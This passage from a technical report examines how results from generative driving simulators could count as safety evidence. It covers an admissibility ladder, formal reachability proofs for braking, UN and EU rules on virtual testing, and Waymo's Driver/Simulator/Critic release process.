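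In July 2026, Oefinger and colleagues proposed an *admissibility ladder* of five levels, L0 to L4, that a generative simulator must pass in order before its results count as safety evidence. The table applies the levels to a test in which another car cuts in on a motorway.

| Level | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0: plausible video | Scores for image quality and consistency over time | The motorway looks real and the cars keep their shape |
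| L1: response to actions | Different commands lead to correspondingly different drives | Braking and changing lanes produce different videos |
| L2: declared limits | Agreement with real behaviour within stated conditions and a stated drive length, and refusal outside them | The simulator accepts dry daylight for up to four seconds and refuses snow |
| L3: traceable failures | A method for separating simulator errors from policy errors, calibrated on real failures | After a crash, engineers can show whether the policy braked late or the other car jumped forward |
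| L4: agreement with the road | A measured correlation between simulated and real results within the stated limits | Software that handles cut-ins badly in simulation also does so on real motorways |

A simulator that has passed only L0 and L1 provides no safety evidence in this scheme. The pass mark for L1 is also low. A model only has to match the commanded manoeuvre significantly more often than chance, so with eight manoeuvres and 400 clips, matching it in about 16 per cent of clips would be enough. Vista passed even though it carried out the wrong manoeuvre in two thirds of the drives.

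L2 is much more demanding because the simulator has to recognise when a test has left the range of its training data. One possible method is *conformal prediction*. A developer takes n ordinary clips that the model didn't train on and gives each a score for how unusual it is. After sorting the scores from lowest to highest, the developer sets the alarm threshold at this position in the list:

position = (n + 1) × (1 − accepted false-alarm rate), rounded up

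With 999 clips and an accepted false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the 990th score. A new clip from the same kind of driving then has at most a 1 per cent chance of triggering the alarm.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not how often the detector will notice an unfamiliar situation, which is what matters for L2. It also holds only if the new clips come from the same mix of driving as the old ones, and a new policy can change that mix by driving differently.

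Another method is to train several copies of the model and reject a test when their predictions disagree, but copies trained on the same recordings can share the same errors.

A detector that strictly rejects unfamiliar tests would also reject many of the rare events that developers want generative simulators for. Engineers could still use Waymo's simulated elephant, for example, to help find faults, but a pass in that scene would be hard to defend as safety evidence.

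Oefinger and colleagues tested Vista and Epona but completed only one part of L2, the limit on drive length, and didn't compare the models' reactions with real ones. They write that more computing power wouldn't have taken them further, because the remaining steps need real-world data or methods that don't exist yet. L3, for instance, needs records of real failures, such as moments when a safety driver took over, and these are scarce.

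They also acknowledge that nobody has established whether the levels are in the right order or whether passing all of them is enough. The order is debatable because a company can have evidence for L4 without having passed L2. Xiaomi, for example, has published results in which simulated rankings match road rankings, but it hasn't published the limits within which its simulator is valid. Under the ladder's rules, that match wouldn't count yet. Without stated limits, nobody knows which future tests the match covers, even if the rule seems strict.

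There is more reason to doubt that the levels are sufficient, because none specifically requires a test for survivorship bias. A developer could check at L2 that generated cars follow one another at realistic distances and never check whether the model shows a crash. L4 would reveal the problem only if the road results included enough crashes or near misses. L4 also requires only a correlation, which doesn't show that the simulated failure rates are right.

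The ladder is most useful now for describing what a developer has shown. Oefinger and colleagues present it as a shared vocabulary, not a mandatory standard, and suggest that developers state which levels their simulator has passed and on what evidence.

### Proving that a car stops

Another approach is to replace sampled drives with a mathematical proof. A proof can cover every starting position in a range, including those that fall between the 10,000 positions a test might sample. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, first published in December 2025) presents such a method.

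Their world model is *deterministic*, which means that the same input always gives the same output. It takes the distance to a stopped car and the ego vehicle's speed, and draws the one image that the camera would record. A small neural network looks at the image and chooses how hard to brake. Two equations then give the distance and speed a tenth of a second later:

new distance = distance − 0.1 × speed

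new speed = speed − 0.1 × (k × braking + a), but never below 0

Braking lies between 0 and 1, k is the strength of the brakes, and a is the deceleration without braking.

The proof tracks ranges of values instead of single drives. Suppose the car starts 6 to 8 metres away at 6 to 6.4 metres per second. After one 0.1-second step, its distance must lie between 5.36 metres (6 − 0.64) and 7.4 metres (8 − 0.6). The program also calculates bounds on every pixel the world model could draw for the starting range, then on the braking commands the network could give, and then on the new speed. It repeats this for 20 steps, or two seconds. If even the worst values in the resulting ranges meet the requirement, so does every start in the original range.

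Here, the car must never hit the one ahead and must end no more than 3.5 metres behind it. Without the distance limit, a car that stopped far too early would pass.

The calculated ranges also include combinations that can't occur, so they tend to grow with each step. When they become too wide to show either success or failure, the program splits the starting range into smaller pieces and tries again. When brake strength and natural deceleration varied, it could show success or failure for only 44 per cent of the possible starts within its 800-second limit. Most of the excess width came from the images, not from the equations of motion.

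Geng and colleagues made the model deterministic to keep these ranges narrow. Earlier work used image generators with a random input, so a proof had to cover every value of that input, including some that produce images no camera would record. On ten smaller braking problems, the range for the safety margin was on average almost four times as wide with a random-input generator as with the deterministic model.

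But a model that draws one image for each position can't represent changes in lighting or weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a model with a few extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range. A successful proof then covers every combination of conditions within those ranges.

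Their proof method settles a starting condition by either proving it safe or finding a drive that fails. On an emergency-braking problem with grey images, it settled every starting condition, including the 38 per cent that the best earlier method had left open. With colour images and their own world model, it settled more than 80 per cent.

Both methods give stronger results than sampling, but for much simpler worlds. Judging by its published layer sizes, the model that Geng and colleagues use has about 31,000 parameters, compared with about 2 billion for OmniDreams. The smaller model was trained on camera images from the CARLA simulator, not from a real street. Its images are grey and 96 pixels on each side, and the other car never moves.

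The proof also holds only for the world model, not the real car, as Geng and colleagues state. They suggest measuring how far the real system can depart from the modelled one. If road tests showed that the real car nearly always stops within 30 centimetres of the predicted position, a proof that the modelled car stops with 50 centimetres to spare would be useful evidence about the real one. Nobody has made this measurement for their system yet, and it requires the same kind of comparison with reality as ordinary accreditation.

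Another problem is that Geng and colleagues train the model partly by rewarding images that make the tested braking network act as it does on the original camera images. When they gave this reward far more weight in one experiment, the error in the braking images nearly tripled, yet the simulated car's path came closer to the correct one. The model had learned to suit that braking network instead of reproducing the camera images, so a tester couldn't assume that the model would work for the network's next version. Geng and colleagues gave the reward much less weight for their main results, and Akinwande and colleagues don't tune their model to the braking software at all.

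### What regulators accept

Regulators already accept simulated results for automated driving if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible. The most important new rules come from the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations, and they exist in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale, while Global Technical Regulation 26 is also meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

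The forum adopted the new rules in June 2026, but Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations notified the member countries that the regulation will take effect unless more than one fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026). It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

According to UN News (2026), manufacturers will have to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft global rules by the law firm Sidley, says the rules rely on a general safety-assurance process instead of explicit performance figures. The rules combine simulation with track and road tests.

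Regulators will base much of their decision on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an index page with reports from the UN meetings, records that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer can therefore include simulated results even if no regulator has approved that type of simulator in advance, but it has to justify the weight it gives them.

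GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that a June 2026 proposal would require manufacturers to document the scope of every simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. This requirement resembles the declaration of limits at L2 of the ladder, although the summary doesn't mention a mechanism for blocking tests outside those limits.

The official assessor can also run tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims, and may do so in simulation if the toolchain is suitable. GlobalAutoRegs notes that these tests can take place at or beyond the edge of the car's approved operating conditions. A world model trained on the company's normal driving probably has the least data there, so it may work for the manufacturer's routine tests but not for the assessor's.

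The UN summaries discuss virtual testing in general and don't single out learned simulators. Countries are still working on guidance for applying the rules. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Work on a second phase of the rules began in October 2026, and virtual testing is on the agenda. In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed considering special requirements for cars in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. Its concerns were that such a model's decisions are hard to inspect, its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. All three concerns apply equally to a learned simulator, though Japan raised them about driving software.

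EU Regulation 2022/1426 already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It provides for criteria to assess a manufacturer's validation results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains". Assessors consider what the toolchain can do, how accurate it is, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much training its users need, and whether it suits the intended tests. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, has published technical guidance on how to do this assessment.

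These criteria don't depend on how a simulator works, so a manufacturer could in principle apply them to a world model. Accuracy would be the hardest to establish, for the same reasons as in the ladder. The EU amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to allow unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking. Other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations per type each year. The amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, changes a diagram and a paragraph on safety management in the assessment annex but leaves the criteria for virtual toolchains unchanged.

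The UN has a separate regulation for driver-assistance systems, where a human remains responsible. The regulation, published on EUR-Lex, has its own annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

**Britain.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the detailed requirements to further regulations. Britain also belongs to the UN agreement behind Regulation 185 and has been active in the second phase. In a September 2026 paper, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, it points out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them. Such gaps would leave a manufacturer unsure what evidence an authority will accept, whatever kind of simulator it uses.

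**United States.** No federal approval procedure requires a manufacturer to accredit its simulator before selling an automated car. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and "advanced testing methodologies" among the possible chapters. In January 2026, American officials said they intended to publish the draft global rules for public comment.

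**China.** At the same UN meeting, China's representative said the country's regulation is based on the draft global rules but has additional and more detailed provisions. The meeting report doesn't say whether any of them concern simulation.

Standards bodies haven't yet set criteria for accepting results from world models. Oefinger and colleagues cite a 2024 white paper from the engineering association IEEE that describes world models as an emerging simulation technology but doesn't define when their results are acceptable. A manufacturer that submitted such results today would therefore have to persuade the authority case by case.

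### DriveSafeSim and Waymo's release decisions

DriveSafeSim could help fill this gap. It is a project by Wayve and the University of Warwick, funded by the British government, on using world models in formal safety evaluations. GAIA-3, the model named in the project's description, has 15 billion parameters and was trained on about ten times as much data as its predecessor, according to EVMagz.

The two partners had already worked together on DriveSafeAI, a £1.8 million project to develop safety methods and datasets for self-driving vehicles and provide evidence for future regulation (University of Warwick, *Test environment projects*). DriveSafeSim doesn't appear to have published any results yet, so the claim that GAIA-3 closely matches real driving still rests on Wayve's own early studies.

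The most useful result would be a comparison of simulated and real outcomes on drives that Wayve didn't use to build or tune GAIA-3. Some of those drives would need to be ones where the driving software failed, because a simulator that always predicted a safe outcome would perfectly match a set of safe drives. Warwick's involvement would add most if its researchers chose the drives and Wayve had to submit the simulated results before seeing the real ones.

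Waymo uses simulation as one stage in deciding whether to release new software. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three systems called the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. The Critic analyzes recordings of driverless trips and flags poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives to that driving, trains the Driver on them, tests the new version in the Simulator, and uses the Critic to check that the fault is gone. The company releases the software only after it has used its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk".

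A release at Waymo therefore requires a good simulated result, but that result alone is not enough. The car also runs separate software that checks each planned path as it drives and may catch some mistakes that simulation missed.

The Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from the same large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo presents this as an advantage because improving that model can benefit all three, but sharing a model could also give them the same blind spots. If the shared model has learned too little about how people move around a roadside breakdown, the Driver may plan badly there, the Simulator may generate the people unrealistically, and the Critic may not detect the problem. Waymo also trains the Driver with the Simulator and Critic, which makes a high score from them weaker evidence of safety.

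Waymo's design reduces this risk by also representing the scene as a list of objects and their positions, which a conventional program can check for collisions without relying on the generated images. Waymo doesn't say how much of the Critic's judgement depends on such checks.

Waymo also writes that "no amount of simulation" can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when driving themselves. It says the same of trips with a human test driver, since other road users and the car itself may behave differently when nobody is at the wheel. Waymo has an interest in saying this because it has far more driverless experience than most competitors, and the statement is mainly about learning from real driving, not about the evidence for a release. The company hasn't published how much weight simulated results carry in its safety framework, or how much simulator error it allows for.
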